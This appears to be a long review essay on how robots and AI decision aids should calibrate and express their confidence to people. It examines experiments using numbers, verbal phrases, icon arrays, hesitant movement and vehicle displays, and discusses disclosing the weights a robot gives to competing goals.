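
The amount of evidence matters more when she can wait for further results. Three more failures would lower the first robot's record to 58% and leave the second's at 78%. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard distinction between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from variation that no model can remove, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's information. More trials reduce only epistemic uncertainty.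 A person who hears "78%, from nine trials" has a reason to ask for more tests that "78%" alone doesn't give her.

### Where robots get their figures

A robot can produce a confidence figure in several ways, and each can go wrong.

| Source | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Bayes' rule combines readings with assumed error rates | An assumed rate is wrong |
| Classifier output | The model assigns a probability to each label | Many models are overconfident |
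| Ensemble | Several separately trained models answer, and their disagreement measures uncertainty | Models with the same training data can share a mistake |
| Dropout | One model answers many times with random parts switched off | Every run shares the model's blind spots |
| Language model's statement | The model gives its confidence in words or numbers | It can be confident and wrong |
| Track record | Engineers count past successes | The new task differs from the old ones |

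Engineers can correct an overconfident model by comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy on a set of test cases. If predictions made with 95% confidence were right only 85% of the time, they can lower the stated figure to 85%. The correction works only while new cases resemble the test cases.

Confidence is especially hard to define for robot foundation models, general-purpose models that let a robot attempt almost any task on request. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model may give a probability for each movement, but the user wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. If a task takes 50 movements, each with an independent 99% chance of going well, and one failure ruins it, the robot succeeds only 61% of the time. If the robot can recover from a failure, its chance of success is higher. When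 a model has learned by imitating demonstrations, its probability can reflect how likely a person would be to make the same movement, so it can be high even when the object is too slippery to grip.

Calibrating a model like this requires comparing its predicted success on whole tasks, including ones the robot hasn't tried before, with the robot's actual success. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of estimation as an open area of research. They didn't need a working estimator for their experiment because they took success rates that other teams had recorded and presented them to participants as the robot's estimates.

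### What miscalibrated confidence does to people

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with a screen-based aid. For each puzzle, people chose one of five answers, saw the aid's scripted advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles.

Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label calibrated if it is high for right advice or low for wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw advice with calibrated labels, but by 2 points when the labels were reversed. When people began with a wrong answer and the aid recommended the right one, they usually switched if the label was high but usually refused if it was low.

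This differs from calibration in the usual sense, which describes a set of reports, not a single answer. A label that was always high for right advice and low for wrong advice would reveal the answer. In the experiment, the labels matched the advice in eight puzzles and were misleading in seven, which is barely better than chance. People would have done better to ignore the labels, but the results suggest that they followed them. Accuracy dropped significantly when the aid gave a wrong answer labelled as high confidence, which Fregosi and colleagues found particularly striking. People were probably more inclined to accept the wrong answer in those cases.

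Participants also rated advice as more useful when the aid sounded confident (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), while matching labels raised the rating by only 0.12. A company that set its robot's stated confidence according to what users found helpful would have an incentive to exaggerate it. The experiment doesn't show that labels are better than no labels, because the puzzles differed between conditions and nobody saw advice without a label.

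*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two screen-based experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw advice from an AI. The advice was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%. The researchers considered warning people a natural remedy, so in the second experiment they told participants before ten practice photographs whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and showed them afterwards which answers had been right.

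| Average stated confidence | Warning and feedback | People who recognised the fault | Misuse (following wrong advice) | Disuse (rejecting correct advice) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (calibrated) | No | No fault | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | No fault | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 26% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
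| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 74% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 29% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 76% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |

About a quarter of people noticed without help that the aid's confidence percentages were wrong, and about three-quarters noticed with help, but their decisions were hardly better. They followed less of the overconfident aid's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. They had lost trust in its answers as well as its percentages, though the answers were as good as before.

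The wording of the warning may have contributed. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, whereas the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have discounted the advice twice as much as she should. An instruction to "subtract 10 points from every figure I give" would have been easier to apply, but nobody has tested it here. The warning also came together with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown.

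Deliberately exaggerating an aid's confidence might still help if people habitually discount what it tells them. Fregosi and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. In the scout robot example, exaggeration would be dangerous for people who use the figure properly. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a building is safe but reports 96%. A person who compares the reported figure with the break-even point of 93.3% leaves her gear off, and loses an expected 90 seconds to save 60.

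### Can people learn to correct the figure?

People may learn from experience what a warning fails to teach them. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an on-screen AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a set of moving dots. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could go only by the AI's stated confidence. After each judgement, they learned whether they had been correct.

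| Confidence signal | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (low confidence meant right) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence, but reversal was harder to correct for. By the study's criterion, 44% of people in the reversal group failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

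Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula in log-odds:

log [v ÷ (1 − v)] = b + w × log [c ÷ (1 − c)]

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much the person responds to changes in its confidence. On average, people started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69. A person with those values treats a stated confidence of 50% as 65%, 90% as 89%, and 10% as 29%.

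After each result, both numbers change in proportion to her surprise. Suppose the AI says 90% and is wrong, and her learning rate is 0.1 (an invented figure). Her trust b falls to 0.51 and her sensitivity w to 0.49, so she will treat the next 90% as 83%. If the AI is repeatedly wrong at high confidence, w can become negative, and she then takes high confidence as a sign that the AI is more likely to be wrong. This happened with people who mastered the reversed signal. For those who failed, w ended near zero, which means they had stopped using the stated confidence.

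A robot's user would find it harder to learn how far to trust stated confidence. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so people saw about 25 errors. With a robot that is wrong in one case out of six, a user would need about 150 cases to see as many, and a pharmacist may never find out whether a recommendation was right. The signal in the experiment was also unusually clear, because with the settings Li and Steyvers used, the standard AI was right more than 99% of the time when its stated confidence was 70%. Participants mainly had to find a cut-off above which to believe it. Learning that 80% means 70% requires finer judgement and many more examples.

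### When a person's confidence follows the machine's

A person choosing between her own judgement and a robot's needs to know how sure she is of her own. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li and colleagues tested whether an AI's confidence changes a person's confidence in her own answers. On screen, 270 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence on each question before seeing the AI's. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%.

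People's average confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was removed. Feedback on correct answers weakened the effect. People were right only about 64% of the time, so most had no reason to be as confident as the AI. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. Before the AI was introduced, more accurate people were slightly more confident, but afterwards that link was no longer detectable.

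Every group worked with an AI, so practice may account for some of the change. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, also found signs of alignment in a screen-based experiment with 159 people. Participants became better calibrated when they answered before seeing the AI's advice, but Cau and Spano attribute the improvement to excessive agreement with the AI. A person can therefore get a good calibration score by copying a well-calibrated AI.

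Suppose a pharmacist and a robot disagree about which of two medicines a tablet is. She is 65% sure and the robot is 80% sure, both are calibrated, their evidence is independent, and neither medicine was more likely to begin with. The odds that the robot is right are 4 ÷ 1.86 = 2.15 to 1, or a 68% chance. If her confidence has drifted up to match the robot's 80% with no new evidence, the two answers look equally likely, and she may keep her own when she should change it. A robot can reduce this risk by recording her confidence before it states its own, but the experiment suggests that the robot's figures from earlier cases will still influence her.

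### Was the nurses' lost confidence a harm or a correction?

At a hospital, Rollwagen and colleagues tested a screen-based scheduling aid with 16 people, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The aid forecast how many nurses each shift would need and how many would be absent. One version showed only the forecast. Another added a shaded band for the range of likely values, and a third also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out.

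On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence in their decisions averaged 5.00 with the plain forecast, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with the band and past forecasts. Only the drop from 5.00 to 3.94 was statistically significant.

The drop in confidence would be a useful correction if the plain forecast had made people overconfident and if confidence fell most on the days with the least reliable forecasts. The study can't show whether confidence fell this way, because participants gave only one rating for each version of the display. One participant did say that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan spare staff, which is how the band should work.

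The other results suggest confusion. When asked which days were most or least uncertain, many participants looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even with a note explaining how to read it. With the band, they were less confident about identifying the days that needed a staffing change, but they remained good at it (an accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1 with the band and 0.96 without). The researchers had also drawn the bands by hand to suit the questions, so there was no measured uncertainty to compare with participants' confidence.

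On this evidence, the drop looks more like a harm than a correction, at least for reading the forecasts. Whether the managers would have staffed their wards better is a separate question. An uncertainty band can help with staffing only if its reader can act on it, such as by putting another nurse on call, and one participant asked what to do with the uncertainty.

### What people want to know about a robot's success rate

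Sheidlower and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about physical robots. They showed videos of robot arms doing 16 household tasks, such as stacking cups or moving a carrot from a sink to a plate, and analysed answers from 101 people. Before each video, participants saw some combination of four facts, or none: the robot's estimated chance of success, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task, and a failure on that task. These robots acted instead of giving advice, so the person's decision was whether to let them act.

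Higher success rates made people more confident and more willing to have the robot do the task at home. Descriptions of failures did not increase their comfort, but most people found them useful. Of the four facts, only the robot's estimate helped people predict whether it would succeed. People given that estimate were right 61.9% of the time.

That is a modest result. The tasks had an average success rate of about 66%, and the researchers chose at random whether to show a success or a failure, according to each task's rate, so someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. People may also have read too much into the robot's estimates, which averaged only about 76% when people were most confident of success.

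The researchers counted 31 answers in favor of trusting real records and 30 in favor of trusting the robot's estimates, and 19 people said that a record's value depended on how similar the tasks were. None of these preferences concerns the number of attempts in a record, though a success rate based on few attempts is imprecise. The study's example, four successes in five attempts, gives a 95% interval for the success rate from 38% to 96%.

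When Sheidlower and colleagues asked what else would help, 38 people wanted more of the same kinds of information. Others asked about the robot's strength, sensors and speed, how it copes with unfamiliar surroundings, how bad a failure would be, and whether it could recover. In a second study, 14 people watched a physical robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. Participants again asked about speed, and some also asked about the space it would need and whether a failure could damage anything or hurt anyone. One worried about a can falling on a tiled floor.

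People can't answer that last question from a confidence level alone, because a robot that succeeds 90% of the time may be good enough for handling soup cans but not a vase. Supporters of need-based disclosure could reasonably ask that the robot say "I may drop this" before it gives any percentage.

### The conditions under which confidence helps

The case for stating confidence depends on the figure being calibrated, varying between cases, and adding to what the person knows. A figure can meet the first two conditions but not the third. For example, if a robot is unsure about smudged labels and the pharmacist can't read them either, she learns little from being told that its confidence is 55%.

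In some research reviewed by Cau and Spano, confidence figures did not reliably improve joint decisions. But few of the experiments here meet all three conditions and also include people who saw no figure.

| Experiment | Calibrated | Varies | Adds information | Comparison without a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, simulated scout robot | Not established | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fregosi and colleagues, puzzles on screen | No, by design | Yes | Hardly | No |
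| Li and colleagues, city photographs on screen | On average, for one aid | Yes | Not established | No |
| Li and Steyvers, dots on screen | No, by design | Yes | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues, incomes on screen | Nearly, on average | Yes | Probably | No |
| Rollwagen and colleagues, nurse scheduling on screen | Not measured | Yes | Only for those who could read it | Yes |
| Sheidlower and colleagues, videos of physical robots | Yes, by construction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

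Only the study of robot videos meets every condition, and it measured predictions rather than decisions. The study of the simulated scout robot gives the best evidence of better decisions. Its users may have benefited partly because they had a safe option when the robot was unsure. Someone who hears "55%" at the door can put on her protective gear without working out what is inside, whereas someone with a logic puzzle still has to find the answer. A confidence figure should therefore be most useful when the person can take a precaution, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague.

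A decisive experiment would use a physical robot that gives everyone the same recommendations. The first group would see no figure, and the second would see the robot's overall success rate every time. The third would see a calibrated figure that varied between cases, and the fourth would see that figure raised by 10 points. If the third group did no better than the second, the benefit would come from knowing the robot's general reliability, which could simply be printed on its case. Half of each group would have a safe fallback like the gear. Everyone would state their own answer and confidence before seeing the robot's, and the researchers would count how many wrong recommendations people rejected and how many correct ones they accepted.

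The researchers would first have to calibrate the robot, which may take the most work. To confirm to within 5 percentage points that the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, they would need about 140 such answers. At 60% confidence, they would need about 370. They should then repeat the check somewhere darker or more cluttered, because users will take the robot to such places.

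## Expressing confidence in numbers, words, pictures or movement

After engineers calibrate a robot's confidence, they must decide how the robot should express it. Many of the experiments testing whether confidence figures help show a percentage on a screen. A robot arm in a noisy factory may have no screen, and nobody would hear it speak, but it can show low confidence by hesitating, as people do.

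### Packing pills with a hesitant robot

Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, used a physical robot arm to compare hesitation with a picture as ways of expressing confidence. They told 36 people that a mishap at a factory might have left some pills defective. The arm assessed a box of pills, showed how confident it was that they were sound, and put the box in a package. The participant added a second box that the mishap had not affected, then sent the package for shipment or more testing. The robot gave no recommendation, and some participants said they wished it had told them what to do.

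For 18 people, a phone clipped to the arm displayed an icon array, a grid of 100 small pill boxes in which the number of white boxes matched the robot's confidence. It included no figures. For the other 18, the arm hovered over each box before picking it up, then carried it to the package, and did both more slowly when it was less confident. If c is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule was

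waiting time = 6 × (1 − c) seconds

travel time = 5 + 5 × (1 − c) seconds

At 100% confidence, the arm didn't wait and took 5 seconds to carry the box. At 90%, it waited 0.6 seconds and took 5.5 seconds. At 19%, it waited almost 5 seconds and took 9 seconds.

The researchers chose these two formats after 60 people watched videos of the arm online and classified its confidence as low, high or 100%. With about ten people per format, the results are rough.

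| Format | Correct at 100% | Correct at 91–98% | Correct at 16–23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon array | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Bar graph | 77% | 63% | 90% |
| Gauge | 80% | 57% | 77% |
| Waiting and travel time | 50% | 53% | 97% |

Only two or three people in ten correctly classified 98% confidence when it was shown as a bar graph or a gauge. The missing 2% of a bar is easy to overlook, whereas an icon array shows it as two dark boxes. Hesitation conveyed low confidence very well, but people had trouble using it to tell high confidence from complete confidence.

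In the main experiment, each person packed three batches of ten boxes. The robot was 100% confident throughout one batch, mostly 90–99% confident in another, and mostly 15–25% confident in the third. In each of the last two batches, the researchers gave two of the ten boxes a confidence from the opposite range.

| Result | Icon array | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Average number shipped per batch of ten | 4.7 | 7.0 |
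| People who shipped all ten at 100% confidence | 7 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| People who changed their minds at 100% confidence | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

### Which group decided better?

Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as correct only when the robot was 100% confident. They conclude that the icons led people to test good pills unnecessarily and suggest that a robot that is repeatedly 100% confident should show this through movement.

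By the same definition, though, the icon group made better decisions overall than the movement group. Only ten of each person's 30 packages came with 100% confidence and should have been shipped, an average of 3.3 per batch. The movement group shipped an average of 7.0. Even if its members shipped all ten of those packages, they each also shipped an average of about 11 that they should have tested. The reported averages imply that people in the icon group wrongly shipped at most about seven each.

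The difference at 100% confidence is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the format made no difference, groups this small would still produce a gap as large as 12 against 7 about 18% of the time. The difference in how many people changed their minds is stronger evidence, because a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

Unnecessary testing also did no harm in the experiment, because testing cost nothing. In a real factory, the threshold for shipping would depend on the costs, like the threshold for gear at the scout robot's door. If a defective package costs 20 times as much as a test, shipping is worthwhile above 95% confidence. Shipping at 97% would then be the right decision, but it is a mistake under the researchers' definition. Some people in the icon group said they had used a threshold of exactly 95%.

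People in the movement group could hardly have applied such a threshold. Under the hesitation rule, each percentage point of doubt adds 0.11 seconds, so a box at 90% takes only about half a second longer than one at 95%. Participants tended to describe the moving robot as either confident or not. Schömbs and colleagues take the extra shipments as a sign that this group was less cautious. Many of them may instead have never noticed the doubt at 90–99%, as the online test results would suggest.

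A second problem is with how the study measured people's reading of the robot's confidence. After each batch, the questionnaire asked people to estimate the robot's average "uncertainty" as a percentage, but the researchers treated the answers as estimates of its confidence. Someone who had seen ten boxes at 100% confidence and took the question literally would have answered 0. If four of the 18 people in a group did that and everyone else answered 100, the group's average would be 78%. The actual averages for that batch were 75.6% with icons and 87.9% with movement. This difference doesn't show that people read movement more accurately, because the icon group may have included more people who took the question literally.

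The more basic finding, that people could tell low confidence from high, doesn't depend on the answer to this question. On average, they shipped 7.2 packages from the high-confidence batch and 1.9 from the low-confidence one.

Several people in the icon group distrusted the robot because it was 100% confident about every box. Schömbs and colleagues treat this as a drawback of the display, since it led people to test pills that the robot was sure about. But a broken sensor could also produce 100% readings every time, and a calibrated robot should very rarely report 100% confidence, so the icons gave people a reason to wonder whether something was wrong. In the movement group, the arm moved normally when it was fully confident, and only a few people became suspicious. A factory that followed the researchers' suggestion would therefore make this kind of fault harder to notice.

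### What "very likely" means to the listener

A speaking robot can express its confidence with a phrase instead of a number. Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020), in *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, studied which percentages people associate with phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly not" in the context of travelling in an autonomous vehicle. People broadly agreed on the order of the phrases, but were less consistent about the percentages than the researchers had hoped. The researchers recommend using phrases together with numbers, and add that numbers alone don't guarantee understanding because most people struggle with probability.

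An organisation can also define its phrases. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. A robot could use the same scale, but its listeners would have to know the definitions, and the ranges might still be too wide. At the scout robot's door, it makes sense for the person to leave her gear off only if the robot is more than 93.3% confident that it is safe to do so. "Very likely safe" covers both 91%, when she should wear the gear, and 99%, when she can leave it off.

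*Expressions of robot confidence and their effect on trust and acceptance* (2021) compared numerical statements of confidence, such as "I am 95% confident", with verbal ones, such as "I am very confident". Twenty-six people played the shell game, in which a player has to pick the shell that hides an object. Milo, a physical humanoid robot, recommended an answer and stated its confidence in one of the two ways. People were more likely to trust Milo when it gave a number.

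That result doesn't show that numbers lead to better decisions, because people trusted Milo whether or not its advice improved their results. The two statements may also have expressed different levels of confidence. If most people take "very confident" to mean 85%, the number gave them more reason to trust the robot. In a fairer test, researchers would first ask people what percentage they attach to the phrase, then use that percentage in the numerical version.

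Robots that speak through a language model can also mislead people by giving long answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge on screen how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged its accuracy better. A robot that is unsure about a tablet should therefore express that doubt in its wording and avoid adding a long explanation.

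### How a robot navigator chooses its phrases

A designer also needs a rule for turning the robot's calculations into words. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that explains the movements of a simulated robot crossing a large office floor. The robot chooses most of its moves using "Advisors", small procedures that each represent one reason, such as getting close to the target or keeping away from obstacles. Each Advisor scores every possible move from 0 to 10, and the robot makes the move with the highest total.

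If someone asks how sure the robot is, the program calculates three quantities:

agreement: G = 2 × m × (1 − m), where m is the chosen move's total divided by the highest possible total

support: T = (chosen move's total − average total) ÷ standard deviation of the totals

confidence: L = (0.5 − G) × T

G runs from 0 to 0.5, and a low value is supposed to mean that the Advisors agree. The program then looks up a phrase for each quantity.

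| Quantity | Least sure | In between | Most sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (G) | Above 0.45: "My reasons conflict" | 0.25 to 0.45: "I've only got a few reasons" | Up to 0.25: "I've got many reasons" |
| Support (T) | Up to 0.75: "don't really want" | 0.75 to 1.5: "somewhat want" | Above 1.5: "really want" |
| Confidence (L) | Up to 0.0375: "not" sure | 0.0375 to 0.375: "only somewhat" sure | Above 0.375: "really" sure |

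In an example from Korpan and colleagues, four Advisors score four moves, and the totals are 5, 19, 21 and 22. The robot chooses the last move, which the Advisors scored 10, 10, 2 and 0. That is 22 out of a possible 40, so m is 0.55 and G is 0.495. The four totals have a mean of 16.75 and a standard deviation of 7.93, so T is 0.66. L is then about 0.003, which is in the lowest range. The robot answers, "I'm not sure about my decision because my reasons conflict." It adds that it doesn't really want to make this move more than any other.

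The answer suits this case, since two Advisors strongly favoured the move and two opposed it. However, G depends only on the Advisors' average score, so it doesn't measure whether they disagree. Suppose all four give one move a 5 and each of the other three a 0. They agree completely, but m is 0.5, G is 0.5 and L is 0, so the robot again reports that it isn't sure because its reasons conflict. The standard deviation of the Advisors' scores for the chosen move would distinguish the two cases, since it is 5.3 in the first and 0 in the second.

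L also measures how the Advisors scored the moves, not the probability that a move will turn out well, and all of them could favour a corridor that turns out to be blocked. Korpan and colleagues chose the cut-offs after inspecting thousands of decisions, and describe them as ad hoc. They planned to refine the cut-offs and phrases by testing them with people. In the simulation, the robot was "not" sure of 55% of the moves it chose by adding up scores, and "really" sure of only 2.4%. A person who heard "I'm not sure" at every other step would probably start to ignore it. The designers could calibrate the phrases by counting how often the moves described by each phrase turned out well, and reserve "not sure" for the kinds of move that often fail.

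### Vehicles that show their confidence

Pedestrians have only a few seconds to interpret a vehicle's signals. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tested two ways for a driverless car to express confidence, using a simulated car in virtual reality. Wearing headsets, 26 people physically walked across a virtual street at night as the car approached. In one version, a screen on the front of the car displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other, the car expressed its confidence through the way it braked:

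- For high confidence, it slowed from 11 metres per second to 4, sped up to 6, then stopped.
- For low confidence, it slowed from 11 to 2, sped up to 7, then stopped.

People found the percentage more visible and intuitive, and it improved their sense of safety and their trust. The braking patterns were ambiguous, especially at low confidence.

This comparison put movement at a disadvantage. With the percentage display, the car always braked smoothly, even at 20%. With the braking patterns, it sped up again towards the pedestrian even when the pattern was meant to show high confidence. People may have disliked that more than the lack of a number. A fairer version would have used smooth braking for high confidence and uneven braking for low.

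The car also stopped every time, so the experiment couldn't show whether either signal helped people judge when it was safe to cross. A display that made them feel safer could even be harmful on a car that sometimes failed to stop. Nobody had explained the signals beforehand, so "20%" could have referred to whether the car had seen a person, whether that person wanted to cross, or whether the car would stop.

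A driver can watch a display for longer, but has to keep looking at it. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues had 34 people ride in a simulated self-driving car for 20 minutes while searching for targets on a tablet. Fog made the car's sensors less reliable. Only one group saw an animated heart with its rate beside it, which beat 50 times a minute in clear weather and 140 times in thick fog. At the end, in thick fog, the car asked the driver to take control 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

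| Measure | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to a collision | 2.77 seconds away | 1.64 seconds away |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first reaction | 2.09 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. The drivers with the display apparently took over more safely because they already knew what was happening on the road. As the fog thickened, they trusted the car less and watched the road more, while the other group did neither in the same fog.

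The display also took up attention. Drivers with the display solved fewer of the search tasks, even in clear weather, and spent about 12% of the time before the takeover looking at it. Kunze and colleagues report that it raised workload, but perceived effort was the only questionnaire item that rose significantly. Participants particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. In an earlier driving study by Helldin and colleagues, drivers with a display that showed uncertainty as a row of seven bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without it, but took over faster. The attention a display demands therefore seems to depend on its design and on what else the driver is doing.

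Each driver experienced only one takeover, which came when the heart was beating at its fastest. The experiment therefore doesn't show how drivers would cope if the car failed in clear weather with the heart at 50.

### Matching the format to the task

No experiment here compared all four formats on the same task, so the following choices rest partly on how each format works.

| Format | Precision | Background noise | Time | What the person needs | Suitable task |
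|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One percentage point | A problem only if spoken | Short, if she knows her threshold | Comfort with percentages | Deciding whether to wear gear |
| Phrase | A wide range | A problem only if spoken | Short | The same understanding of the phrase as the designer | Casual advice, or to accompany a number |
| Icon array | Good when few icons are dark | No problem | Longer, if she has to count | Good eyesight and a screen nearby | Explaining a risk to a patient |
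| Movement | Two levels | No problem | Slows the robot | A view of the robot and a sense of its normal speed | Drawing attention to doubtful items on a packing line |

The scout robot at the door should give its confidence as a number, because words, pictures and movement aren't precise enough. The person would need to wear her gear if the robot were 92% confident that the building was safe, but not if it were 95% confident. Under the hesitation rule, the robot's pauses in these two cases would differ by a third of a second. If she finds percentages difficult, the robot could report that about 8 in 100 buildings like this one are dangerous. She might still give that figure too much or too little weight, as people often do with stated probabilities.

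A packing-line worker who handles hundreds of boxes can't study a grid of icons for each one. Movement would suit her better if the designer replaced the gradual rule with a single obvious pause. The arm could move normally when the robot's confidence is above the factory's threshold and stop for 3 seconds when it is below. This would also save time on the most doubtful boxes, because the gradual rule adds 8.8 seconds at 20% confidence.

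The arm can also pause for other reasons, such as a person standing in its way, and a worker who has seen many of those pauses may start to ignore all of them. A small screen could show the confidence percentage during each pause. She could then tell a box at 94% from one at 20% without the constant checking that the drivers disliked. The screen should also show how many boxes in a row have come through at 100%, because an arm with a stuck sensor would never pause.

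## Revealing the weights on goals and probabilities

A robot's confidence is only part of the reasoning behind its advice, however clearly the robot expresses it. To get from "a 22% chance of danger" to "wear the gear", the robot must also weigh how bad an injury is compared with a lost minute.

### The same belief, opposite advice

A planner usually combines the two by calculating an expected value: it scores every possible outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds the results. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, score outcomes as

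reward = −(health weight × health lost) − (time weight × time lost)

and give the robot and the person separate weights.

At the scout robot's door, using gear takes 60 seconds. If an injury counts as I seconds, going in without gear at a 22% danger adds an average penalty of 0.22 × I seconds. The two options break even when I is 60 ÷ 0.22, or about 273 seconds. An adviser that counts an injury as 900 seconds recommends the gear, while one that counts it as 180 seconds recommends going straight in. Both can truthfully report that they are 78% confident the building is safe, but their user can't tell from that figure why they disagree.

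Bhat and Shi put people in a similar position. In a simulated town, students searched 40 sites per mission and decided at each one whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, and students lost 5 health points if they met a gunman without it. They saw the chance of a threat, the average search times and a recommendation, but not the weights used to produce the recommendation.

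In one experiment with 24 people, the adviser began with no information about each person's priorities. People followed the advice at about 28 of the 40 sites when advisers kept their own weights, and at about 36 when the adviser learned each person's weights from their choices and adopted them. Trust also rose from about 0.43 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance, scored by each person's own stated priorities, did not improve significantly. In the other experiment with 30 people, the adviser started with a good estimate of what people like them wanted, and adapting made no difference to trust or agreement.

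Adopting the person's weights therefore removes many disagreements, but it doesn't show her what the robot assumes. She may want to know its assumptions before it has watched her make 40 choices.

### A raw weight needs a unit and a range

The most literal disclosure would be "safety 0.8, speed 0.2", but people can't tell how cautious those weights are unless the robot also says what it multiplies by them. Suppose it counts injuries one by one and measures time in minutes. An injury then counts as much as 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 minutes, or 240 seconds. This is below the 273-second threshold for advising gear, so the robot advises going in without it. If the robot measures time in hours, the same weights make an injury count as much as 4 hours, and it advises gear.

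Many planners avoid units by rescaling each goal from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst. The weights then depend on the range. If the available routes take between 10 and 12 minutes, a full point of speed is worth 2 minutes. Adding a 30-minute route stretches the point to 20 minutes, so each minute counts a tenth as much as before. The robot may now prefer a different route, although nobody has changed its weights and nobody would take the 30-minute route. (Feature weights have the same problem with units.)

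Bare numbers can also impress people who don't understand them. In *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), 96 students from an AI course and 53 people with no AI background watched videos of three simulated robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons in ordinary language, one announced each move, and one displayed only its Q-values, which are learned estimates of how much future reward each possible action will bring. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

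The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it more intelligent. Many assumed they could use the numbers to diagnose faults. People without an AI background ranked the three robots about equally for intelligence, although they preferred plain announcements to numbers on every other measure. One said, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

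Participants ranked the robots and made no decisions, so the study doesn't show that numbers lead people to accept bad advice. Labelling the numbers might also have helped. But even a labelled Q-value adds all the goals together, so someone who sees scores of 3.1 and 2.8 for two actions still can't tell whether the difference comes from safety or speed.

### The break-even point

The robot can report the value at which its advice would change instead of reporting its weights: "Wear the gear if an injury would be worse for you than losing about 4½ minutes." The person then only has to decide whether an injury is worse than that, not exactly how much worse. Most people could answer immediately, but the question becomes harder as the danger falls.

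| Chance of danger | Gear is worth 60 seconds if an injury counts as more than |
|---|---|
| 22% | 4½ minutes |
| 5% | 20 minutes |
| 1% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.1% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The robot could also fix the penalty for an injury and report the break-even probability, which is the 6.7% threshold for a 900-second restart. This would help a person who knows the penalties but doubts the robot's sensors, while the table is more useful to someone who accepts the robot's probability but may not share its priorities.

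A break-even figure is only as accurate as the belief used to calculate it. The faulty camera makes a 9.6% danger look like 5%, so the robot gives a break-even cost of 1,200 seconds when the correct figure is 625. Someone who counts an injury as 900 seconds would read "20 minutes", agree with the robot and go in unprotected when she should have worn the gear.

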